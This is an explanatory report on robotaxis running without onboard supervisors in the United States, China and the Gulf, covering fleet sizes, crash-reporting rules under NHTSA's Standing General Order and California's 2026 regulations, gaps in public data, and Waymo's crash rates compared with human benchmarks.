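# Robotaxis without onboard supervisors in the United States, China and the Middle East: their safety records and what these show about human supervision

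## What is a robotaxi without an onboard supervisor, and where do they run?

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself using an automated driving system (ADS), which consists of sensors, computers and software. For most of the technology's history, a company employee rode along, ready to intervene. The industry calls an employee at the wheel a safety driver and one in any other seat a safety monitor; "onboard supervisor" covers both. By late 2026, companies in the United States, China and the Gulf were carrying members of the public with no onboard supervisor. People in remote centres still help these cars on request, so "driverless" means only that nobody inside the car is there to drive it.

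### The terms, on one ordinary trip

A company designs its ADS for particular places, roads, speeds and weather, which together make up the system's operational design domain. The ADS should not drive outside that domain, and the company may offer rides in only part of it. In Dallas, for example, Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest American service, has let anyone with its app hail a car since August 2026. That month, its cars kept passengers on ordinary streets even when a freeway was faster, because Waymo had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, its last step before offering freeway rides to passengers.

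During a ride, the ADS performs the dynamic driving task, which means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there. If a cyclist swerves around a parked van, for example, the ADS slows the car and leaves the cyclist room. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), no remote worker continuously watches the car as it drives.

If a road crew blocks the lane and the software finds no acceptable way past, the car sends a request to a remote centre. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere responds with information or a suggested path, and the automated driving system (ADS) continues to drive. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the remote person directly controls the car's movement. Waymo says that its service does not rely on remote drivers.

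If a sensor failure prevents the ADS from continuing, the ADS must bring the car to a safe stop by itself, at the kerb if possible, because no employee is on board to take the wheel. That stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. It still carries some risk, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can block the road and strand its passenger among moving vehicles. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars halted where they were. An industry insider in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) classed that halt as a minimal-risk stop, and guessed that a similar safeguard had stopped Baidu's robotaxis in the middle of Wuhan's roads on 31 March 2026. Baidu has not published the cause of the Wuhan stoppage.

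Most of this vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver watches the road throughout and must correct the car the moment it errs. At Level 4 the ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task within its domain and also reaches the minimal risk condition unaided, so nobody has to stand ready. (Level 3 lies between them: the ADS drives, but a person must take over when it issues a request.)

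Tesla sells private owners a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and a version of that software also underlies its robotaxis, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Two Teslas might take the same corner in the same way, one at Level 2 and the other at Level 4. The difference is whether a human has the duty to notice a mistake. J3016 classifies a system by what its maker designed it to do, so a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when it has a safety driver on board.

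### How the employee leaves the car

Companies usually start with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the ADS makes a mistake. Baidu (2026) announced that its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, began tests with safety drivers in London in July 2026.

The employee may then move to the passenger seat, where Tesla placed its monitors when it opened its Austin service in June 2025. A monitor there can order the car to stop but has no pedals and cannot easily reach the steering wheel.

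Another arrangement puts the employee in a second car. When Tesla removed the monitors from some Austin robotaxis in early 2026, an observer filmed what he called a chase car behind one of them and guessed that Tesla was using it for validation. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reported claims that the monitors had moved into such cars, but said nobody had officially confirmed the cars' purpose. If a person in the following car could stop the robotaxi, a human was still closely supervising the ride, so mileage totals for robotaxis without onboard supervisors may include closely supervised miles.

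Once there is no supervisor in the car or following behind it, companies admit passengers in stages. Waymo announced on 8 July 2026 that its cars would soon drive in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver with no specialist at the wheel, at first with only its own employees as riders. It opened San Diego, Tampa and Denver to the public on 1 September. In Dallas and Houston, it spent about six months admitting people from an interest list before it let everyone in. It admitted nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston during that period.

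A company can also repeat these steps or reverse them. Waymo put a specialist back on board in 2026 for a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, while its older models drove without one. In Wuhan, Apollo Go cars reappeared in July 2026 after a suspension of about three months, and residents photographed some with safety drivers inside, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Whether a company has removed its supervisors therefore depends on the city, the vehicle and sometimes the type of road.

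Tesla's newest model, the Cybercab, has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals, which makes it hard to go back to using a safety driver. Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in parts of Austin in early September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Amazon-owned Zoox also carries passengers in a purpose-built vehicle with no manual controls.

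Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into Waymo in 2016. In October 2020 Waymo opened rides with no onboard supervisor to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. Cruise, another leading company, which General Motors had bought in 2016, followed in San Francisco in 2022, and Baidu began fully driverless commercial rides in Wuhan and Chongqing the same year. In August 2023 California's utilities regulator allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Zoox and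 Tesla began public service in 2025.

### The services in late 2026

On 17 February 2026, Waymo reported that it had 3,000 vehicles and was driving more than four million miles and providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Most later figures come from other sources. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf cites a report by the news outlet Semafor, which relied on unnamed people familiar with Waymo's plans. According to that report, Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and aimed to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

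A city-by-city count supports the first of those numbers. Waymo does not publish a breakdown of its fleet, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduced Bloomberg's attempt at one. Bloomberg counted more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin, with only dozens in newer markets such as Denver and San Antonio. Bloomberg's numbered entries add up to at least 3,600 cars. Herger reported 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial service as of 1 September.

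The most reliable recent ride count comes from the California Public Utilities Commission, to which operators must report. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. California alone had nearly reached Waymo's worldwide total from seven months earlier. At least 2,100 of the 3,600 cars in Bloomberg's count were in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were as busy, Waymo gave about 600,000 rides a week in all, but that estimate may be too high because service in several of the other cities had only just opened. Hubbard also found that nearly half of Waymo's miles carried no passenger. Waymo counts those empty miles as "rider-only", a term that means the car had no human driver or onboard supervisor, whether or not it carried a passenger.

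Tesla's service is much smaller but has grown quickly. By June 2026 it offered what it calls unsupervised rides, with no monitor in the car, throughout the Austin metropolitan area. City officials counted roughly 50 Tesla robotaxis there and more than 250 from Waymo, Reuters reported. As late as 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. By Tesla's own count, its cumulative unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than one million on 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

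The Chinese technology site IT Home listed seven cities where Tesla's robotaxis ran with no monitor on board after Fort Worth opened on 2 November (IT之家, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). The business outlet Jiemian counted eight, including California (界面新闻, *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*, 2026). The difference is probably the San Francisco Bay Area service, which Tesla started in 2025 with an employee in the driver's seat.

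Figures from China need more care because operators often combine supervised and unsupervised driving. Apollo Go is the clearest example. In its second-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported more than 350 million autonomous kilometres, of which more than 240 million were fully driverless, so nearly a third of the distance may have had a supervisor on board. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported more than 390 million kilometres by 31 October and a "global footprint" of 30 cities, but gave no driverless subtotal, ride count or fleet size. The 30 cities include places where Apollo Go is only testing, such as London, where it uses safety operators, and Hong Kong's Airport Island, where it does not. The latest ride figure that covers only fully driverless rides is for the first quarter of 2026, when Apollo Go completed 3.2 million, or about 250,000 a week.

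That quarter ended with the Wuhan stoppage. More than 100 cars stalled, the authorities suspended Apollo Go's service in the city, and the central government froze new licences for the whole industry, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Licensing resumed gradually from July. In August passengers could again book rides in three outlying districts of Wuhan, FintecDaily reported, though users in one of them waited a long time for a car to accept their booking. Wuhan had been Baidu's largest driverless zone, at 3,000 square kilometres. Growth in Shenzhen has made up for some of the lost business. Baidu reported that fully driverless rides there rose by about 170% from the second quarter to the third.

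Pony.ai, Baidu's main Chinese rival, had 1,446 cars on 25 March 2026, according to Pony.ai (2026), *Pony.ai Targets 3,000 Robotaxis in Over 20 Cities in 2026*. It had 2,768 by the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. These totals include any cars that still carry a supervisor. The company operates in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Its Guangzhou area now covers more than 1,000 continuous square kilometres, and the company has begun to deploy cars in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* WeRide, a third Chinese operator, put its domestic coverage at more than 1,000 square kilometres in April, according to Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. Momenta received a permit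 for trials in Shenzhen when licensing resumed.

Chinese companies also supply the technology for the main Gulf services. According to Baidu (2026), Apollo Go received Dubai's first permit for tests with no safety driver in January 2026, started commercial driverless rides there in March, and joined the Uber app on 20 August, initially in Umm Suqeim and Jumeirah. Baidu says it doubled the Dubai fleet in the third quarter but doesn't give the starting number. WeRide and Uber announced driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. Apollo Go and the local company AutoGo also run a driverless commercial service there, on Yas Island. Response.jp's *Baidu、完全無人タクシーの商用サービスをアブダビで開始…中東初* (2026) called that service the first in the Middle East, although WeRide and Uber had announced theirs earlier. WeRide and Uber also opened a service in Riyadh in late 2025, with an employee on board.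 Pony.ai began charging fares in Doha in early 2026.

| Service | Where | Supervisor on board? | Who can ride | Fleet | Rides or distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13 US metropolitan areas (Sept 2026) | No; public rides without one since 2020 | Public | About 4,000 (Oct 2026) | 400,000+ rides and 4 million+ miles a week (Feb 2026); 357,000 rides a week in California (Sept 2026) | Herger; Stumpf; Waymo; Hubbard |
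| Waymo, Hyundai Ioniq 5 | US tests | **Yes** (July 2026) | No passengers yet | – | – | Waymo |
| Tesla, Texas and Florida | Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando, Tampa | No; removal began in Austin in early 2026 | Public | About 50 in Austin (June 2026) | 1 million+ miles in all (3 Sept 2026) | IT之家; Reuters; James |
| Tesla, California | San Francisco Bay Area | **Yes**, at the wheel (2025) | Public | – | – | Company announcements |
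| Zoox | Las Vegas, San Francisco | No, since 2025 | Public in Las Vegas; waiting list in San Francisco (late 2025) | – | – | Company announcements |
| Apollo Go, China | Wuhan, Shenzhen and other cities | No on fully driverless rides; **yes** in some Wuhan cars (July 2026) | Public | Hundreds (April 2026) | 3.2 million driverless rides (Q1 2026, all countries) | Baidu; The Straits Times; The Straits Times |
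| Apollo Go, Hong Kong | Airport Island | No, since July 2026 | Tests only | – | – | Baidu |
| Apollo Go, London | Brent | **Yes** (July 2026) | Tests only | – | – | Baidu |
| Pony.ai, China | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen; others starting | No in its driverless cars; their share of the fleet is unclear | Public | 2,768 worldwide (Sept 2026) | – | wallstreet-online; Asianet Newsable |
| WeRide, China | 1,000+ square km (April 2026) | Varies by city | Public | – | – | Reuters |
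| Apollo Go, Dubai | Umm Suqeim, Jumeirah and other areas | No, since March 2026 | Public | Doubled in Q3 2026 | – | Baidu; Baidu |
| Apollo Go and AutoGo | Yas Island, Abu Dhabi | No, since the commercial launch (reported Feb 2026) | Public | – | – | Response.jp |
| WeRide and Uber | Abu Dhabi | No, since Nov 2025 | Public | – | – | Company announcements |
| WeRide and Uber | Riyadh | **Yes** (late 2025) | Public | – | – | Company announcements |
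| Pony.ai, Qatar | Doha | Unclear | Fare-paying passengers | – | – | Pony.ai |

The three largest published records differ widely in distance, the easiest measure to compare. Apollo Go's fleets covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.6 million miles a week, which includes supervised driving. Waymo was already driving more than four million miles a week in February. By 3 September, Tesla's cars had driven fewer unsupervised miles in total than Waymo drove in two days at its February rate. Over that distance, a type of crash that happens once in several million miles would probably not yet have occurred, regardless of how well the cars drove.

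## What must operators report when something goes wrong?

Outsiders need a robotaxi service's crash count and mileage to judge how safely it drives. In the United States, crash counts come mostly from the companies, which report under the Standing General Order (SGO). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, first issued the order in 2021. California collects further data, including mileage. Authorities in China and the Gulf also oversee operators, but they publish very little of what they learn.

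### One crash, from contact to public file

Suppose a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel pulls away from a kerb in Phoenix and clips a cyclist, who falls, grazes an elbow and rides on. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, determines whether the company must report the crash.

The order binds only manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named and served with it, so private owners don't have to report. There were 106 of these manufacturers and operators in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). If one company built the car and another runs the service, one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information.

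A crash is reportable only if the ADS was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. This window matters most for cars that still carry an onboard supervisor, because a supervisor who takes the wheel two seconds before impact does not exempt the crash from reporting.

The event must also meet the definition of a crash, which means a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The robotaxi can be involved without touching anything. For example, it would count as involved if the cyclist had swerved into a parked van and someone alleged that the robotaxi's sharp braking contributed.

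The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice", which can come from the car's own data, a passenger's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company cannot wait to verify the facts. It has five calendar days to report if the crash killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an air bag in any vehicle or led to a vehicle being towed, or if a vulnerable road user was struck, meaning anyone not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. The Phoenix cyclist is a vulnerable road user, so the company has five days whether or not the cyclist was injured.

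Companies report lesser crashes monthly, by the 15th of the following month. They must report a crash if they expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that sum, they must report it only if the robotaxi was the sole vehicle involved or struck something. A company must therefore report a robotaxi that backs into a van and does $600 of damage, but not a van that does the same damage by backing into a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA designed the rule to filter out cases in which another vehicle hits a stopped robotaxi, although it accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the car is stationary.

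On the form, the company identifies the vehicle and gives its movement before the crash, the damage, the worst alleged injury, and whether the ADS was engaged and within its operational design domain. It also describes the crash in its own words. If it later learns something materially new about a crash that had to be reported within five days, it must file an update the following month. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

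NHTSA posts the reports on its website every month. It doesn't verify each one before publication, and in 2026 it rejected proposals for independent checks because they would delay the reports and burden companies further. It compares the filings with police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints, and it can open an investigation when something looks wrong.

### What a company may withhold

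A company can claim confidentiality for only three items on the form: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. The narrative matters most to outside readers. Without it, they may learn that a robotaxi moving straight ahead hit a cyclist in daylight, but not that the cyclist had run a red light or that the car had hesitated halfway across the junction.

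Practice differs between companies. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven developers of automated vehicles about their remote workers, and their replies appear in a collection that opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo wrote that it does not redact its crash narratives or seek confidential treatment for them. Zoox wrote the same of its own, and added that they would show whether remote staff had played any part in a reportable event. (Both companies kept back how often their cars ask for remote help.)

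Tesla withheld its crash narratives through 2025 in both of NHTSA's files, the one for automated driving and the one for Level 2 driver assistance. In its reply to Markey, dated 26 March 2026, Tesla did not commit to publishing them in either file. Some indirect evidence suggests that fully redacted narratives have since become rare in the automated-driving file. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reviewed that file up to August 2026 and excluded only 15 of 2,668 distinct crashes because the narrative was too short to analyse. But a redaction notice might be long enough to pass that test, and the count does not cover the Level 2 file. Tesla's current practice is therefore uncertain for automated driving and more so for Level 2.

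### What the 2025 amendment changed

The Third Amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies previously had to report the most serious crashes within a day; the shortest deadline is now five days. The amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold for minor crashes, ended most duplicate reports of the same crash, and dropped the monthly filing for companies with nothing to report. It also removed form fields that NHTSA did not consider critical to safety. A tow-away alone no longer triggers a report for a Level 2 system, though it still does for an ADS.

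When the department announced the change, Consumer Reports responded in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. It welcomed the decision to keep the order, which press reports had put in doubt, but objected to the new exemptions and to the lack of any real remedy for under-reporting by companies.

The rules have not changed since. In March 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on a three-year renewal of its authority to collect the data. It received fourteen, including four from one person and one from Consumer Reports (2026). Most supported renewal but asked for changes. In May, NHTSA announced that it would keep the order as it stood. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation but had not published a proposal by then. As written, the order requires operators to report until April 2028.

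The amendment makes crash reports from before and after June 2025 harder to compare. If a service's monthly reports fell that summer, it may have had fewer crashes, or it may have had just as many but no longer had to report some of the minor ones. Trends in serious crashes are more reliable, because the main criteria for reporting crashes that involve an automated driving system did not change.

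Commenters asked NHTSA to make each company report its total mileage, because crash rates can't be calculated without it. NHTSA declined, saying that the order is an early-warning system for defects and is not designed to support comparisons between companies. It can demand mileage during an investigation but does not plan to collect it routinely. It declined to require reports of near-misses on similar grounds. Crash rates are therefore available only for companies that publish their mileage or operate somewhere that requires them to.

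### Errors in the public file

The file also needs cleaning before anyone uses it to count crashes. Jang started with 3,773 filings by ADS companies since 2021. Keeping only the latest version of each report left 3,336. Removing parking-lot crashes, cases in which the ADS was not confirmed as engaged, and duplicate reports of the same event from different companies reduced the total to 2,668. Counting every row would therefore overstate the number of crashes by about two-fifths.

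Driverless cars are hard to pick out because companies fill in the form's field for the type of driver or operator differently. Waymo enters "None" for a car with nobody on board, while Cruise, before it closed, entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Adding the remote entries raises the total to 576, but may include cars that someone was steering remotely. NHTSA also acknowledges that in some of the older entries, companies classified a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, and it has been working with them on corrections.

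Tow-aways are also misleading, because they probably depend more on how a fleet recovers its cars than on how hard they crashed. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was. Damage cannot easily explain the gap, since robotaxis are more often the stationary vehicle in a collision. More likely, companies tow any car that cannot resume driving by itself, even if its only damage is a cracked sensor.

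The narratives have gaps even where companies publish them. Jang had a language model judge from each narrative whether the crash was serious enough for a police report, and compared its answers with the form's other fields. In 18% of crashes with an air-bag deployment, the model answered no because the narrative never mentioned the air bag, and the same thing happened in 7.5% of injury crashes. The model also tended to adopt the operator's account of who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking party, but the model identified it as such in only seven. That is partly a weakness of the model, but a human reader working quickly could make the same mistake.

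NHTSA expects far more reports in future. Its paperwork estimate assumed 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, 2,810 of them under the five-day rule. That yearly total is more than Jang found in the whole file after five years, but it is a planning figure, not a count of actual crashes.

A car with no supervisor often fails by stopping, but the SGO covers only crashes, so even a perfect file would omit stops that cause no crash. If many robotaxis stalled at once in Dallas, as they did in Wuhan, the SGO would require no report unless a vehicle hit something. NHTSA might still learn of the stall from complaints or the press, and the company would still have to report any safety defect it found.

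### Why California's disengagement figure disappears

For about a decade, outsiders who wanted to compare self-driving companies used reports filed in California. An earlier rule of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with a testing permit to report, within ten days, any crash that caused injury or property damage. Once a year, companies also had to report their test miles and their disengagements, the times when the car left automated mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over.

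For years, newspapers ranked companies by miles per disengagement. This was a poor measure because each company decided which takeovers safety had required. Apple's filing for 2018 shows an average of roughly one disengagement per mile over the year. But in July Apple had begun to count only "important" disengagements, and on that basis it reported about one in 2,000 miles. Most of the difference must have come from the change in counting.

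The ratio also depends on where a company tests and whom it employs. Driving among double-parked lorries in central San Francisco will produce more takeovers than driving the same distance on wide suburban roads. A cautious supervisor who brakes early will add more to the count than a slower colleague who gives the car time to respond. Neither report shows what would have happened without the intervention. A company also has good reason to test its weakest software in the hardest places, since testing is meant to find faults, but doing so makes its ratio worse.

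Disengagement reports covered only testing, not commercial service under a deployment permit. As Waymo moved its established cars from testing into paid service, their miles dropped out of the annual report, and tests of newer software and vehicles made up more of the remaining miles. Waymo's reported miles per disengagement could therefore fall even as driving in its passenger service improved.

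Counting disengagements in the deployed service would not have solved the problem, because nobody is on board to take over. When the ADS encounters something it cannot handle, it may get advice from a remote worker and carry on, and that event stays in the company's own logs. It may instead stop, and California's new rules try to capture these stops. It may also make an error that an onboard supervisor would once have corrected, which becomes public only if it ends in a reportable crash.

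### California's rules of 2026

The California DMV's new regulations were approved on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions applied at once. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV now requires data on miles travelled, and it described system failures, immobilisations and hard braking as its new measures of safety.

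California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what a company must submit when it first applies to run a Level 4 service:

- the miles it has tested in automated mode within its intended domain
- copies of the collision reports it sent to NHTSA over the previous year
- its hard-braking events over the previous twelve months
- a summary of every vehicle immobilisation over the same period.

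For a Level 3 system, which has a driver to fall back on, the last item is instead a report of failures that prevented the system from performing the driving task. Both lists depend on the reporting sections in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

NHTSA has no equivalent to this duty to report stoppages, but the duty applies only to companies that do not yet hold a deployment permit. Waymo has held one for years. If it wants to add a city or a new vehicle model, it must complete at least 25,000 further test miles and submit an updated safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the service is safe enough. The application rule does not require a summary of stoppages at that stage, although the DMV may ask for one. How much California learns about stalled cars in an established service therefore depends on the DMV's other reporting requirements and on what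 else it chooses to ask for.

The list does not include requests for remote assistance, so the state may not know how many there are. The DMV does set qualifications and training for remote workers, and a company must notify it when those workers change. In its reply to Markey, the developer Nuro wrote that the DMV reviews the company's California remote assistants and adds them to the relevant permits.

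Since July, companies have also had to certify that police and firefighters can reach, within 30 seconds, a remote worker who knows the car's situation. If an emergency official orders a company to clear an area, the company must direct its fleet out within two minutes. Inside Global Tech adds that police officers may now issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and that the company has 72 hours to respond. If the DMV publishes these notices, they could become a useful record of bad driving that injures nobody.

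The DMV can now restrict a permit without suspending it. It may cut the fleet, the area or the operating hours, or require the company to put a test driver or other support person back in the car. If a company's reports show a bad enough record, the DMV could therefore make it bring back onboard supervisors.

A second state body, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates the carriage of passengers. Operators in its programme report trips and miles, including miles without a passenger. In November 2024 the commission decided to require more data, including data on stoppages. The mileage is the CPUC's most useful data for calculating crash rates, because it can be combined with Waymo's California entries in the federal file. Tesla's supervised Bay Area service began under an ordinary charter permit, so it contributed no data to this programme.

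Outsiders get less information in other states. Austin, Texas, publishes a log of incidents that residents and city staff report, including blocked traffic. The log is useful for finding cases, but it is a weak basis for comparing companies because it includes only incidents that someone took the trouble to report.

### China and the Gulf

Three ministries jointly issued China's national rules for road tests and pilot services in 2021. After a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle, the company must inform the city or provincial authorities within 24 hours. It must submit a written analysis within five working days after the police assign responsibility. It must also send the authorities a progress report every six months. The car must keep data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or system failure. California's corresponding rule for deployed cars covers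 the 30 seconds before a collision.

The transport ministry's December 2023 guidelines for commercial services go further and provide for cars to send key operating data to local authorities in real time. In principle, a Chinese city could therefore learn that a robotaxi had stalled sooner than any American regulator would. Cities also add their own rules, such as those that took effect in Shenzhen in 2022 and in Wuhan and Beijing in 2025. It is unclear whether the permits that the authorities began to issue again in July 2026 carry new reporting duties.

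Almost none of this reaches the public. China has no national database that the public can search by company or crash. For several years from 2018, a Beijing industry body published annual reports on road testing that included companies' mileage, but these covered tests with safety drivers and were never extended to driverless services. The public now relies mainly on what companies choose to put in their financial results, on occasional police notices and on passengers' videos. These sources leave gaps; for example, no one has yet published the cause of the Wuhan stoppage.

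In the Gulf, each authority licenses operators individually. Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023 gives that power to the emirate's Roads and Transport Authority. In Abu Dhabi the Integrated Transport Centre oversees the services, and in Saudi Arabia the Transport General Authority supervises the Riyadh trial. As licensing bodies, they can set reporting conditions and ask for records. The detailed conditions are not generally public, so an outsider cannot tell whether an operator must report a stalled car or only a collision. None of the three authorities is known to publish robotaxi crash records regularly, and the public learns about the services mostly from company announcements and official statements about expansion.

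A lack of reported crashes is much weaker evidence of safety in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen than in Phoenix. In Phoenix, a company that hides a serious crash breaks a federal order and risks a large fine, and journalists can check the reports. In Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen, a company could report a crash in full to the authorities without the public learning of it.

### What an outsider can obtain

| Jurisdiction | Miles | Crashes | Narratives | Stoppages without a crash | Requests for remote help |
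|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No; some companies publish their own | Yes, monthly, if they meet the SGO's criteria | Yes for Waymo and Zoox; Tesla's current practice uncertain | No | No |
| California | Yes, for services in the CPUC's programme | Yes, through the federal file and state reports | As in the federal file | Partly; the state collects some data, but public access is unclear | No |
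| China, national and city | Company totals only, often mixed with supervised driving | No regular file | No | No; press and passengers' accounts | No |
| Abu Dhabi | Company announcements only | No file known | No | No | No |
| Dubai | Company announcements only | No file known | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Company announcements only | No file known | No | No | No |

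## How often do Waymo's driverless cars crash?

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates from its federal crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million rider-only miles in four metropolitan areas, or roughly one reported crash every 180,000 miles. Most of the federal reports describe minor contact. Crashes with a reported injury occur about once every 1.5 million miles.

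Waymo's crash rate needs to be compared with how often people crash on the same streets, a figure known as the human benchmark. Waymo makes this comparison on its Safety Impact hub, a public web page. Using data up to June 2026, Waymo reports that its rate of injury crashes is 82% below the benchmark and its rate of crashes with serious injury or death is 95% below.

### From a crash report to a rate

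Take again the Phoenix cyclist who grazed an elbow when a robotaxi clipped the bicycle. The company's report to NHTSA gives "Minor" as the worst alleged injury. Waymo starts from these public reports and sorts them by outcome, and one crash can fall under several:

- Any injury: someone alleges an injury of any severity, including an injury of unknown severity that appears only in the narrative.
- Air bag in any vehicle: an air bag goes off in the Waymo or in any other vehicle in the crash.
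- Air bag in the Waymo: an air bag goes off in the Waymo itself.
- Serious injury or worse: the report alleges a serious injury or a death, and the police report then records somebody as killed or with an "incapacitating" injury.

The cyclist's crash counts under the first outcome only. Waymo leaves out reports in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police statistics don't count such vehicles either. It sorts crashes without regard to fault, then divides the total for each outcome by its rider-only miles. Through June 2026, there were about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles.

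The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Scanlon and colleagues, a group mostly from Waymo, published the method in 2024. They included only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways.

The comparison also counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a Waymo car that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure makes its cars look much worse than they are.

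NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for crashes with any injury to allow for them. If it does so by dividing by 0.68, the correction adds 47% to the human rate, and without it the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy air bags, so any of these missing from police records would make the benchmark too low and Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

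The last step is to weight the human crash rate by where Waymo's cars drive, using a method that Chen and colleagues devised. Suppose human drivers in a county have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 4.8, because that is how often people would crash if they drove where the fleet drives. Waymo makes this calculation over a grid of small map cells. The adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, since the human mileage figures are annual averages.

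### The figures to March and June 2026

The hub covers only the five metropolitan areas where Waymo has driven the most miles. The table shows Waymo's figures through March 2026, when the total was 220.6 million miles, and through June. Each pair lists Waymo's crashes per million miles, followed by the human benchmark.

| Area | Million miles to June | Any injury, to March | Any injury, to June | Serious or worse, to March | Serious or worse, to June |
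|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 271.3 | 0.71 / 3.91 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.01 / 0.23 | 0.01 / 0.21 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.57 / 2.03 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.70 / 7.25 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.03 / 0.44 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.91 / 2.42 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.70 / 3.35 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.17 |
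| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.93 / 6.60 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.00 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.22 |

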